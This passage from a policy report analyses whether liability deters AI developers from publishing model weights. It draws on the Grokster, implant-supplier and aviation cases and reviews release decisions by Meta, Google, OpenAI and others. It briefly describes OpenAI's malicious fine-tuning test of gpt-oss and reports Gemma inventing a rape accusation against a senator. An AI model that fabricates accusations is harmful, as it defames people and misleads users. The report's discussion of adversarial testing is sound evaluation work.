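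It is harder to show that liability caused the change in design. *Peer-to-Peer and Indirect Liability*, a teaching text on these cases, says that programmers quickly built decentralised networks after the order against Napster. But Gnutella, the network Morpheus used, first appeared in March 2000, four months before a judge first ordered Napster to stop. Decentralised networks also had engineering advantages, since they needed no costly central storage and no single server failure could bring them down. The record companies had sued Napster in December 1999, so the lawsuit may have influenced Gnutella's design, but there is no comparison group of file-sharing programmers who faced no legal threat.

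In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005, full text on FindLaw), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the Ninth Circuit and held that a company is liable for its users' infringement if it distributes a product with the aim of promoting that use, even if the product also has lawful uses. The Court found plenty of evidence of such an aim. StreamCast had courted Napster's users and drafted an advertisement that asked where they went "when the lights went off at Napster". Grokster and StreamCast both sold advertising, so they earned more from heavier use, and neither had tried to filter out copyrighted files. The Court added in a footnote that a failure to filter would not be enough by itself. On remand, the trial court found that StreamCast had induced infringement.

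Giving up control therefore remained a defence for companies that did not encourage infringement. The Court declined to decide whether a company could be liable merely for distributing software it knew people used mostly to infringe. Six justices split evenly on that question in separate opinions. Justice Ginsburg and two others thought Grokster and StreamCast might be liable on this ground too, while Justice Breyer and two others thought the software's lawful uses were substantial enough to protect the companies.

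If courts applied this reasoning to open weights, a developer that advertised its model to people looking for help with fraud would resemble StreamCast, while one that published a general-purpose model with ordinary documentation would not. This rule would be more lenient toward developers than the negligence standard that Ramakrishnan defends, under which victims could sue a developer that had added no safeguards. Because it is a copyright rule, courts need not follow it in physical injury cases.

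Copyright owners could trace file sharing more easily than victims can trace the misuse of an open model. They could search the decentralised networks themselves, and from September 2003 the record industry filed thousands of suits against individual users. Someone whose savings are stolen with a model's help cannot search the internet for the copy the thief used. The cases are more alike on ability to pay, since the Supreme Court recognised that when huge numbers of people infringe, suing the distributor may be the only practical option. The largest difference is that Grokster and StreamCast earned more with every additional download, while a developer that gives away its weights usually earns nothing from a particular use, harmful or not.

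Companies could also respond by building nothing. The law professor Michael Carrier interviewed people in the industry about Napster's fall and concluded that entrepreneurs and their investors had cut back on new music technology because of the lawsuits (discussed in Picker 2013). Interviews cannot show how much they would have invested without the litigation, and people whose ventures failed may prefer to blame a lawsuit.

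### Whether law can make companies keep control

Picker wants the law to reverse the lesson developers took from Napster, that giving up control over a product reduces liability. Sony could not change the video recorders it sold in the early 1980s after they were sold, and in 1984 the Supreme Court declined to hold it liable for what buyers copied. Makers of software that connects to the internet, however, can update every copy. Picker argues that a maker without this ability has usually chosen not to have it, and he suggests treating such a product as "recklessly isolated". He also doubts that file-sharing companies had given up control, since an upgrade to the software Grokster used spread through the network during a dispute with StreamCast and cut off StreamCast's users.

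He proposes two tests:

- A maker that lets go of its product would be liable if people used it mainly to infringe, and would probably also have to take sensible steps in the original design to prevent infringement.
- A maker that keeps the power to update its product would be safe as long as the product had substantial lawful uses, but it would have to keep improving the design to reduce infringement.

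Picker expects a stricter liability test for makers who give up control of their products to encourage them to keep it. The rule would work that way for file-sharing software, because nearly 90% of the files on one network were copyrighted. For a general-purpose AI model, it might do the opposite. Most people use such models lawfully, so a developer that published the weights would easily pass the stricter test and would only have to design the model sensibly before release. A developer that hosted its model would pass the milder test but would have to keep fixing the model for as long as it was running. The rule would favour hosting only if the test for published models depended on how serious the harmful uses are as well as how common they are.

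Model weights also fit neither of Picker's categories well. He answers the objection that users can refuse updates by noting that makers can give software an expiry date. An expiry date does not work for weights, which are a file of numbers that people can run with any compatible program. A developer can keep the power to update a model only by withholding the weights, so requiring that power would rule out open release, as a broad shutdown duty would.

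The law professor Jonathan Zittrain feared the kind of control that Picker wanted to encourage. In *The Future of the Internet and How to Stop It* (2008), he contrasts personal computers, on which anyone can run new software, with "tethered appliances", which their makers can alter after sale. He expected viruses and other security problems to drive buyers towards appliances, and warned that judges and regulators would then order makers to change devices people already owned. In one of his examples, a patent case, a judge ordered the television company EchoStar to switch off the recording function in boxes in its customers' homes, although an appeals court put the order on hold.

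Both writers describe companies that kept control for reasons other than liability. TiVo's recorders had to connect to the company to download television schedules. Napster, relaunched as a legal service, rented out songs that stopped playing when the customer stopped paying. Hosted AI models earn money in a similar way, and in the worked example enough hosting income outweighs any push from a current-control rule. The file-sharing companies gave up control partly because they had no lawful service to sell, so their behaviour probably overstates how a profitable AI company would react.

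### The suppliers of implant materials

The best study of suppliers that remain exposed to liability after a sale is *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019). It examines what happened when American lawsuits reached the companies that sold plastics to medical implant makers.

In the 1980s, Vitek was the leading maker of jaw joint implants. Surgeons then found that its implants were breaking up and damaging bone, and Vitek went bankrupt in June 1990, facing many lawsuits. Patients and their spouses, 1,605 people in all, filed 651 suits against DuPont, which had supplied one of the plastics and had far more money. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, and DuPont's total revenue from the product was a few thousand dollars. DuPont won every suit that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost it more than $40 million.

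Makers of silicone breast implants and their suppliers faced a similar wave of litigation. DuPont stopped selling to companies that made permanent implants of any kind, and Dow Chemical and Dow Corning did the same in 1992. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Many of the rest required buyers to promise to cover the supplier's legal costs and to prove they had the insurance to do so.

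Galasso and Luo use a model to explain why a supplier cannot always offset liability risk by raising its price. A supplier sells the same material to implant makers and to many other industries. Suppose that at a price of *p*, between 0 and 1, a share 1 − *p* of implant makers will buy, and that each sale exposes the supplier to an expected legal cost of *l*. The most profitable price is (1 + *l*)/2. With no liability, the supplier charges 0.5 and half the implant makers buy. If *l* is 0.4, it charges 0.7 and only 30% buy. Once *l* exceeds 1, no price is profitable, so the supplier leaves the implant market and keeps selling to everyone else. A developer that publishes weights for free has no price to raise, so it will stop publishing as soon as the expected legal cost exceeds whatever indirect benefit it gets from openness.

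Galasso and Luo measured the effect on innovation by counting US patents in 2,696 narrow categories of medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They classified a category as implants if at least 80% of its patents were for implants, and compared these categories with the rest. They excluded jaw and breast implants so that the results would reflect the loss of suppliers more than the failures of those two products.

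| What they measured | Comparison | Change after 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Implant patents | Other medical devices | 36% lower |
| Implant patents by American firms | Implant patents by foreign firms | A larger fall for American firms, by about 0.34 patents per category each year |
| Applications to sell the highest-risk implants | Other highest-risk devices | About 50% lower, leaving out two pacemaker categories |
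| Patents on the plastics used in implants | Other chemicals | No significant change |

The two groups had followed similar trends before 1990. Foreign implant makers are a useful second comparison because they faced the same American patients and courts but could more easily buy from suppliers outside the United States. The fall affected firms of every size, though the six largest suffered less, probably because they could offer suppliers insurance or find other sources. The result for applications is less firm than the result for patents because it was only marginally significant when the two pacemaker categories were included. The published version, *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022), also reports a large fall among implant makers and no significant effect on the suppliers' own patenting.

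Congress responded with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998. It protects companies that supply raw materials or components for implants, provided they take no part in designing, testing or making the implant and the material is not defective or dangerous. Implant patenting by American firms began to recover soon afterwards, and four or five years later it was back to its pre-1990 level relative to other devices. It never rose above that level to make up for the lost years, so Galasso and Luo conclude that the missing inventions were lost and not just delayed. They treat the recovery as only suggestive evidence of the Act's effect, since implant makers had also been finding new materials and offering suppliers better contracts.

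DuPont's position resembled that of an open-weight developer in several ways. It sold a general-purpose input, knew little about how each buyer used it, and earned almost nothing from the use that caused the injuries. The buyer that controlled the product could not pay. Galasso and Luo suggest that suppliers might withdraw in a similar way in AI and robotics, where start-ups matter and the harms are hard to predict. The comparison is more worrying for open developers because existing doctrine protected DuPont and it won in court, yet the cost of defending the suits was enough to drive it out of the market.

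Patients knew whose implant they had and could find out that DuPont supplied the plastic, but many victims of a downloaded model will never identify it, so its developer might face far fewer suits than DuPont did. DuPont could refuse to sell to implant makers and still supply car makers and textile firms. A developer that publishes weights cannot exclude the riskiest users, so fear of lawsuits over one use could lead it to withhold the weights from everyone.

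When DuPont withdrew, however, implant makers lost its plastic altogether, while a firm that cannot download a model may still be able to use it through an API. The 36% figure is thus a poor estimate of what AI products would lose if developers switched to hosting. It is more relevant to work that requires the weights themselves, or to cases where a developer has no hosting business and would release nothing.

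A version of the 1998 law for AI would protect developers that publish weights and stay out of the products others build on them. Its exception for defective materials would be hard to apply, because a plastic either meets its specification or does not, while people disagree about whether a model is defective if anyone can train its safeguards away. The law also did nothing for patients whose implant maker had gone bankrupt. For vaccines, Congress had both limited drug companies' liability and created a no-fault scheme to compensate injured people in 1986.

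Galasso and Luo put the cost of the missing devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, using other economists' estimates of what an additional device is worth to patients, doctors, hospitals and manufacturers. They did not fully weigh this loss against the injuries that fewer implants might have prevented, so the estimate shows that the loss could have been large, but not that suppliers should have been immune.

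Galasso and Luo describe two earlier large studies in which greater liability was associated, on average, with more invention rather than less. In the first, big American firms that spent more on liability insurance also spent more on research. In the second, which Galasso and Luo conducted themselves, patenting of medical devices fell in states that reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice suits, which suggests that the threat of being sued makes doctors want safer equipment.

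Galasso and Luo's later paper, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2026), follows leading device companies through product liability suits. After a suit, the defendants introduced fewer new products, and so did other firms in the same category of device. Galasso and Luo found no such decline in other categories and no slowdown in patenting. The lawsuits also appeared to push firms towards safer devices. These companies designed the products that injured people and could improve them, whereas DuPont could not improve a jaw implant. An AI developer is somewhere between the two. It can filter its training data and test its model before release, so liability for those choices might produce safer models. But liability for everything a stranger later does with the weights would put it closer to DuPont's position.

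### Small aircraft after 1994

The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 generally protects manufacturers of small aircraft from suits over accidents involving planes more than 18 years old. Cessna stopped making small piston-engined planes in 1986 and resumed after the law passed. This is consistent with liability having kept Cessna out of the market, but one company's return is not enough to separate the law's effect from the effects of the economy or demand for new planes.

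In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), the economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok used the age limit for a better test, looking at how accidents changed when a plane reached 18 and its manufacturer could no longer be sued. The probability of an accident fell, and the behavior of pilots and owners suggested they were taking more care. The likely reason is that a victim's family could no longer count on compensation from the manufacturer, so those who flew and maintained the plane had more to lose.

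This aviation evidence is the best here for a current-control rule, but it measures how careful users were, not whether manufacturers became more willing to sell. The people who controlled the planes also had unusually good reasons to be careful, since a pilot usually dies in the same crash as the passengers. Someone who strips a model's safeguards and sells the result seldom risks anything comparable, and may be impossible to find, whereas a crashed plane has a registered owner. The manufacturer had also been paid for the plane nearly two decades earlier.

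An 18-year limit on liability would do little for open-weight developers, because a model that is dangerous today will probably be outdated within a few years. A time limit would affect the decision to publish only if it expired while people were still downloading the model, but then the developer would escape liability when its choice to release mattered most.

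## What developers have released, withheld and given as reasons

Since 2023, AI developers have released the weights of some models and kept others on their own servers. They usually explain these choices by citing innovation, safety or competition from China. They have been less direct than the suppliers who stopped selling plastic to implant makers, who said openly that they feared lawsuits.

Liability could motivate a developer to withhold weights or to publish them. The table gives a judgment on whether liability helped cause each of the main decisions. It covers only liability to people harmed by a model, not copyright claims or regulators' fines.

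| Date | Decision | Reason the developer gave | Liability as a cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Meta releases LLaMA and Llama 2 | Openness speeds up innovation | Unlikely |
| September 2024 | Meta withholds its multimodal Llama models from developers in the EU | Unpredictable European regulation | Unlikely, though Meta did state a legal worry |
| November 2024 | Tencent publishes Hunyuan-Large but excludes the EU, the UK and South Korea | None in the licence | Possible |
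| August 2025 | OpenAI publishes gpt-oss | Tests found little added danger | Unlikely |
| November 2025 | Google removes Gemma from AI Studio but leaves the weights available | Gemma was not meant for consumers' factual questions | Likely |
| April 2026 | Meta launches Muse Spark without publishing its weights | Safety | Unlikely |
| August to October 2026 | Meta publishes Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open | AI should not belong to a few companies | Unlikely |
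| October to December 2026 | Mistral publishes Large 4 and Amazon publishes Ergo | Amazon wanted an American alternative to Chinese models | Unlikely |
| To date | Anthropic publishes no weights | Open weights are hard to guard and impossible to withdraw | Possible, but never stated |

### Meta opens, closes and opens again

Meta is the best case to study because it published its leading models, withheld them and published again within four years, while American tort law hardly changed. GZERO Media's *Why Meta opened up* traces the first LLaMA release, in February 2023, to pressure to attract engineers and impress investors. Llama 2 followed in July. Fortune (2023) noted that its licence required any organisation with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, and barred everyone from using the model to improve other language models. Both terms hold back Meta's rivals,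 but they don't prevent injuries or protect Meta if someone sues over one.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in a 2024 essay that he wanted to avoid "locking into a competitor's closed ecosystem", as quoted in TechRadar's *Mark Zuckerberg claims open-source is 'necessary for a positive AI future'*. Time links this to his long quarrel with Apple, which limits what Meta can build for the iPhone and takes a cut of its revenue. Meta earns most of its money from advertising and did not then sell access to its models, so it lost very little hosting income by publishing them. In the terms of the worked example, hosting had almost no lead over release that liability could widen or narrow.

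Meta's position changed when it set out to build the most capable models itself. In July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". The news report *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models* described this as a possible change in priority. Nine months later, Meta launched Muse Spark as a proprietary model, which Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called a clean break from the Llama family. According to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*, Meta cited safety concerns for withholding the weights. A New York Times report, carried by Oman Observer as *Meta unveils an open version of its most powerful AI model* (2026), gives a different account,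 in which Meta turned to a closed model after falling behind OpenAI and Anthropic.

Meta then reversed itself within months. On 10 August 2026, it published Muse Glimmer, a model small enough for a personal computer. This was its first open release in more than a year, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026). On 15 October it published the weights of a far larger model, with 816 billion parameters. Meta says in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that it gave the model extra safety training because the weights would be public, and that the model met the release thresholds in its safety framework. Zuckerberg has also promised that Meta's independent board will approve such criteria and check releases against them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026).

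Safety may well have been a real reason for Meta to withhold weights in April. By October, Meta had done more safety work and Chinese companies had published models close to the American frontier, so one more open model added less danger than it would have in April. The commercial explanation fits the dates at least as well. Muse Spark trailed its rivals on benchmarks, and Nolan (2026) suggests in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that Meta resumed open releases partly to regain momentum.

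Liability is the explanation that fits the timing of Meta's decisions least well. Between April and October, members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and Hawley and Murphy's bill on reckless design, so the risk of having to pay for harm caused by a published model was growing while Meta moved towards publishing. Meta also remained exposed to liability as a host, because it still sells access to Muse models on its own servers.

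Meta's most direct statement about liability is in a securities filing, and it expresses the worry behind a release-responsibility rule. In its *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the first quarter, Meta warned investors that it may lack "insight into, or control over" what others do with the AI technology it licenses to them. It added that technical safeguards and contract terms might fail to prevent misuse, and that misuse could "subject us to legal liability".

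A warning like this is weak evidence of motive, though. American companies list almost anything that could go wrong, partly because the warning helps them if shareholders later sue. Meta's risk factors fill more than 35 pages, and the passage about misuse also mentions the danger that others will use its models to build competing technology, without ranking the risks. Meta also gave this warning before it resumed open releases, so it knew about the risk and published anyway. Meta had $244 billion of shareholders' equity at the end of March, which makes it as attractive a defendant as DuPont was, so if fear of downstream lawsuits governed these decisions, it ought to be among the companies most reluctant to release open models.

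### Google removes Gemma from its own service

Google's treatment of Gemma is the clearest case of a legal complaint changing what a developer offers. In autumn 2025, someone asked Gemma whether Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had ever been accused of rape. Gemma invented an accusation and links to nonexistent news articles. Blackburn wrote to Google accusing it of defamation, and Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people can try its models. Google said it had never meant Gemma for consumers with factual questions, according to Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025). Gemma stayed available to developers through an API.

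The weights stayed available too. In a second letter, on 21 November, Senator Marsha Blackburn wrote that Google acknowledged this and that developers had already put the weights into hundreds of applications. She argued that removing Gemma from one website did nothing to contain the model. According to her office's *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire* (2025), she told Google to shut its models down "until you can control them". Google could not have shut down copies that people had already downloaded, but it chose to keep offering new downloads when it could have stopped.

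After the legal complaint, Google withdrew the easily accessible public service it ran for Gemma but kept supplying copies of the model, for which it could disclaim day-to-day responsibility. A current-control rule would encourage that choice. Starbuck's defamation suit, which also names Gemma, was already under way, and Outlook Business' *Google Pulls Gemma from AI Studio* reported the suit and the withdrawal together. But Blackburn is also a senator who had questioned a Google representative at a public hearing, and a company might well withdraw a product that had insulted someone with power over it, regardless of defamation law. The legal and political pressure came from the same person in the same week, and nothing Google has published shows how much each contributed to the withdrawal.

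Whatever the cause, the episode did not stop Google from releasing open model weights. By August 2026 it had a newer generation of the model, Gemma 4, which Meta used as a comparison for Muse Glimmer.

Blackburn also put the same question to Gemini, Google's main hosted model, which made no false accusation. She concluded that Google had released Gemma without safeguards it already knew how to build. A plaintiff claiming negligence could use the same comparison in court against any company that hosts a well-protected model and publishes a less protected one. Google could answer that some of a host's protections, such as filters, are not part of the weights. A jury might accept that, or might decide that Google therefore should not have published the weights. If juries took the second view, companies that both host and publish models would be in a worse position than those that only publish.

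### Licences that leave out Europe

Some developers withhold weights only in places whose law worries them. Meta's September 2024 terms for Llama 3.2 give people who live in the EU and companies based there no rights in its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. Llama 4, released in April 2025, has the same exclusion. In July 2024, Meta told Axios that it was withholding the multimodal models because of the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". The dispute was about whether the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, allowed Meta to train models on Europeans' posts. Meta planned to release the models in Britain, whose privacy law is nearly the same, because it found British regulators more predictable.

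Meta's decision to withhold its image-reading models from Europeans is a rare case of a developer naming law as its reason, but the details suggest that liability for injuries was not the concern. Meta left the text-only models in the same release available to Europeans, although a chatbot that recommends the wrong dose of a painkiller does the same damage whether or not it can also read photographs. The exclusion also does not cover end users. European consumers can use an app that an American company built on the model, and they are the people who can claim under the EU's product liability rules. A company afraid of their claims would have excluded end users instead.

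Tencent's licence for Hunyuan-Large, a language model it published in November 2024, is broader. It grants no rights in the EU, the UK or South Korea, forbids people there to use even the model's outputs, and contains no explanation for these restrictions. All three places have strict privacy laws, and the EU and South Korea were both legislating on AI at the time. The licence doesn't exclude the United States, where juries award the largest damages, which would be strange if Tencent were mainly worried about injured people suing it. But restricting outputs as well as downloads reduces the number of Europeans who could be hurt, so liability may have played some part.

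Whatever their purpose, such clauses would help a developer sued in Europe, which could argue that it never placed the model on the EU market and that the European company that used it in breach of the licence should be liable for the harm. The developer gives up little by including them, because copies circulate in Europe regardless. A strict rule in one region therefore need not push a developer back to hosting its models, since it can release the weights under a licence that excludes that region.

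Meta's Llama licences require anyone who uses the models to cover Meta's losses from third-party claims over that use, including injury claims. Unlike the implant suppliers that demanded similar promises, Meta does not ask for proof of insurance, and it could not recover its losses from an anonymous or penniless user. The clause shows that Meta's lawyers had considered downstream lawsuits and that Meta was willing to release the models with very little protection against them.

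### OpenAI's open model

OpenAI has hosted its best models since it began selling access to them. In a submission to the US government, it acknowledged that open weights had helped academic researchers and people who wanted to run models on their own devices. It attributed other companies' open releases to brand, recruitment and the wish to attract outside developers. It wrote that its own preference for APIs had let it keep studying and reducing risks that it discovered after launch. OpenAI presented these advantages as safety benefits, though a lawyer defending a host against a negligence claim would also cite them.

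In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss, its first open language model in about five years. Before the release, it tested how dangerous the model could become if misused. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes the method, called malicious fine-tuning. The researchers trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at biological tasks related to creating threats, with access to a web browser, and at hacking exercises in a coding environment. The resulting model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already rated below its "high" danger level in both areas. It may have slightly increased the biological capabilities available from open models. These results contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

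OpenAI therefore gave misuse risk as a reason and tested for it. This concern is hard to separate from concern about liability, because the same test would help OpenAI in a lawsuit. A developer that has measured the worst a malicious user could do with its model, and found that other downloadable models can already do about as much, has good evidence that it took care and that its release made little difference. However, a company mainly concerned about lawsuits might have avoided creating and publishing a record of how its model performs when trained to do harm.

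Revenue explains OpenAI's release of gpt-oss just as well. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI disclosed the model's general structure but not how it routes inputs to different sections of the model. Aleksa Gordic, a former Google DeepMind researcher, told the magazine that companies releasing open models protect their core business by keeping such details private. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, adds that OpenAI approved the release partly because gpt-oss was behind its closed models. GPT-5 came out two days later, and an open model does little damage to sales when it is weaker than the one on sale.

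### The open letter of July 2026 and Anthropic's reply

In July 2026, Trump administration officials were considering limits on Chinese open models after Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to matching the best American models. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, urged them not to restrict open weights. The signatories argued that open models widen access, strengthen competition and spare customers from depending on one supplier. They asked for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, shared training resources, and no "premature restrictions". The letter does not mention liability, although it was an obvious opportunity for the industry to complain about it.

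The signatories conceded that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. In a later lawsuit, a developer could use this concession as a defence under a rule that ties liability to current control. A plaintiff suing for negligence could instead present it as proof that the signatories knew, when they published, that they would be unable to correct a dangerous model or find the people misusing it.

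Twenty-five companies signed at first, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not. OpenAI had signed by a day later, when Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) counted 32 signatories, and Google joined the same weekend. By 3 August there were more than 270 signatories, including Amazon and Mistral but still not Anthropic.

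Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) explains the pattern by how each company earns its money. Nvidia sells chips, and every additional model creates demand for them. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to models that nobody else has, and both were preparing to go public, so it was important to show that they could keep earning from those models. This explanation predicts very well which companies hesitated, but not that OpenAI would sign. However, signing a letter commits a company to little, and Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, thinks OpenAI and Google signed because coverage had come to focus on their absence.

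Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July that the company had never called for a ban on open weights and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He was concerned about capable ones, because they are hard to guard or monitor and nobody can withdraw them. He disputed the letter's claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers, at least in biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly while a vaccine campaign takes years. He asked for mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed, tighter controls on chip exports to China, and action against large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a rival's. He did not propose liability as a remedy or mention it as a reason for caution.

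Amodei's post is about what governments should do, and it doesn't explain why Anthropic has released no model weights. His safety argument covers the company's strongest models but not an old or small one, which by his own account would be a public good once testing had shown it to be safe. There must be other reasons for withholding those models. Anthropic earns its money from access, may want to hide how it trains its models, and would gain little goodwill from releasing a weak one. Liability could also contribute, because even a small release carries some legal risk and would bring in no income to offset it. Anthropic has not said which of these reasons matters.

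The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights* noted that the US government had switched off Anthropic's most powerful model six weeks earlier, and that Anthropic had objected with arguments much like the letter's. Such a shutdown is a risk of hosting a model that is unrelated to damages, and publishing the weights avoids it.

### Revenue, rivals, data and export rules

Among these companies, a developer's distance from the frontier predicts whether it releases its weights better than the law that applies to it. Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) lists Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek, all Chinese, as the leading publishers of open models. Masnick argues that publishing is the quickest way to win users from American companies with better-known products, and that a model many developers build on can become the standard. Most of these companies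 also sell cheap access to the same models.

Western companies in a similar position have done the same. The French company Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October 2026, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that Ergo passed 65% of tasks on Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. Amazon also rents out computers on which people run open models, so it can earn from Ergo without charging for it.

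These challengers operate under Chinese, French and American law, and all of them publish their model weights. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have the strongest models and keep them on their own servers. Meta and Amazon publish weights even though both have enormous assets within reach of American courts. The openness of Chinese developers, who have less to fear from those courts, is therefore weak evidence that liability holds American companies back.

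Developers' reasons for withholding weights are hard to separate because they all grow stronger with capability. A more capable model earns more from hosting, does more damage if people misuse it, and exposes its publisher to larger claims. AI Frontiers describes an unspoken consensus that companies release models that lag the frontier and keep their best ones closed. A company that cared only about revenue would behave this way, as would one that cared only about misuse or only about lawsuits.

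Legal exposure over training data is easier to distinguish from control-based liability. In August 2026, Zuckerberg complained that American laboratories face "many additional restrictions on training data" that foreign ones avoid, as quoted in Michael West Media's *Meta wants lower AI barriers as it launches new model*. A company faces copyright and privacy claims over training data whether it hosts the model or publishes it. Publishing may make those claims easier to prove, because anyone can then test the weights for passages the model has memorised. That would push developers towards hosting, but a law about who controls a model when it injures somebody would not affect that pressure.

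Export and licensing rules favour hosts more clearly, because a host can refuse an account to a foreign army or anyone on a sanctions list and a publisher cannot. AI Frontiers reports repeated proposals in Congress to allow open release only for frontier models that a licensing authority considers low-risk, and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both lobbied for licensing and export controls. In 2026, Chinese models faced the threat of a ban on their use by American companies. In August, however, the administration told developers that it would not put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests, according to Michael West Media, sparing publishers a step that hosts were still expected to take.

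### What would count as a sign of liability

A commentary in AI Frontiers gives the most developed version of the claim that liability discourages open release. Several American states have tried to codify or extend developers' liability for what third parties do with their models, usually with exemptions for small ones. Developers who are not exempt face vague standards of reasonable care that closed companies have mostly shaped through their own practices. A company that keeps control of its model can adapt to these standards, but one that has released its weights has no clear way to comply. This is a plausible account of the incentive, but the commentary does not name a model that a developer withheld because of it.

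The release record can't show whether liability has led developers to withhold any model's weights. A handful of companies make these decisions, and American tort law applies to all the American ones, so there is no similar group outside the law to compare them with. Galasso and Luo could measure the effect of the implant lawsuits because thousands of other medical devices were unaffected. The record also leaves out models that developers shelved without announcing, which is where a strong deterrent would have most of its effect.

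Statements from companies are poor evidence too, because companies choose them for effect. Calling a model too dangerous to publish makes the model sound powerful and the company sound responsible, while citing a fear of lawsuits suggests that the company expects its model to hurt people, and a plaintiff might quote the statement. When a bill is pending, companies instead gain by predicting that liability will end open release, as critics of SB 1047 did. Nobody seems to have surveyed AI developers the way the implant industry surveyed its suppliers, and even an anonymous survey would have some of the same problems.

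The most important limitation of this record is that it comes from years when publishing weights carried little legal risk, since the chatbot lawsuits have mainly concerned hosted models. A strict rule holding developers responsible for the weights they release could deter them even if weak and uncertain liability has shown no sign of doing so.

A few patterns would be harder to explain away:

- Developers train open models to just below a liability threshold, such as a limit on computing power, and hosted models show no such cluster. AI Frontiers calls these thresholds a "regulatory cliff".
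- A company publishes most of its models but hosts the ones likeliest to injure people, such as medical advisers or companions for teenagers, even though they would earn no more from hosting than the rest.
- Rich companies stop publishing after a court awards damages over downloaded weights, and groups with no assets carry on.
- A host that loses a lawsuit closes its service and publishes the weights instead, which would be the mark of a current-control rule.

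Internal documents would be even better evidence of developers' reasons. Sean Parker's note about staying ignorant of Napster's users became public only because record companies sued, and documents about AI companies' release decisions may also become public only through lawsuits.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies from 9 December 2026, will provide the nearest thing to an experiment. It largely exempts non-profits, so they could serve as a comparison group for commercial publishers. If companies begin to exclude Europeans from text-only models while non-profits keep publishing them to everyone, liability will be a much better explanation than privacy, because the privacy rules do not change on that date. A rush of releases just before the deadline would be weaker evidence. Mistral and Amazon both published in the seven weeks before it, but competition from rapidly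 improving Chinese models also gave them reason to hurry.

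## How safety researchers get access to models

If liability did lead developers to withhold weights, researchers who study how AI models fail would be among those harmed. How much it would harm them depends on their work. A researcher can find out whether a chatbot recommends dangerous doses of painkiller by asking it. But she has to look inside the model to find out which part of the network produces the bad answer, and she has to be able to train the model to find out whether further training makes the answer worse.

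### Which research needs the weights

| Kind of work | Least access it needs | What gets in the way on a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Testing behaviour, by asking questions and scoring the answers | Outputs | Refusals, cost and changes to the model |
| Measuring how confident a model is | The probabilities it gives to possible next words | Some hosts reveal none |
| Fine-tuning studies | A training interface or the weights | The host chooses the methods and limits the data |
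| Testing whether safeguards survive tampering | The weights | The host decides what anyone may change |
| Studying internal workings | The weights, or a service that exposes internal activity | Ordinary commercial APIs reveal almost nothing |
| Tracing behaviour back to training | The training data as well | Most developers, open or closed, keep it private |

In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) identified 258 papers from 2019 to 2024 that used open models in ways that require the weights. About two thirds fine-tuned a model and about a quarter examined its internals. Others compressed models, merged them or ran them on unusual hardware. For comparison, they collected 129 papers on GPT-4 or Claude 3, all of which used prompting, meaning the researchers gave the model an input and studied its output. In a separate search for papers that fine-tuned a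 closed model, they found eight.

Miller and colleagues did not look specifically for safety research, and they left out papers that only prompted an open model. Their figures therefore show how people use weights when they need them, but not how much safety research needs weights.

*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) covers 66 safety papers, drawn from the publications of five AI organisations and papers that cited them. None of the 44 papers on alignment (making models behave as intended) or interpretability (explaining how they work inside) relied on an API alone, while five of the 15 on evaluation did. Researchers at companies mostly studied models built by their own organisation. Of the 18 academic papers, ten used open models and five used an API.

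Bucknall and Trager also interviewed 12 researchers. Seven of them, all at universities, said access influenced which projects they took on. One said their lab had "just settled on other projects to avoid the limitations". Counts of published papers miss this effect because projects that never start produce no papers.

### How much researchers use open models

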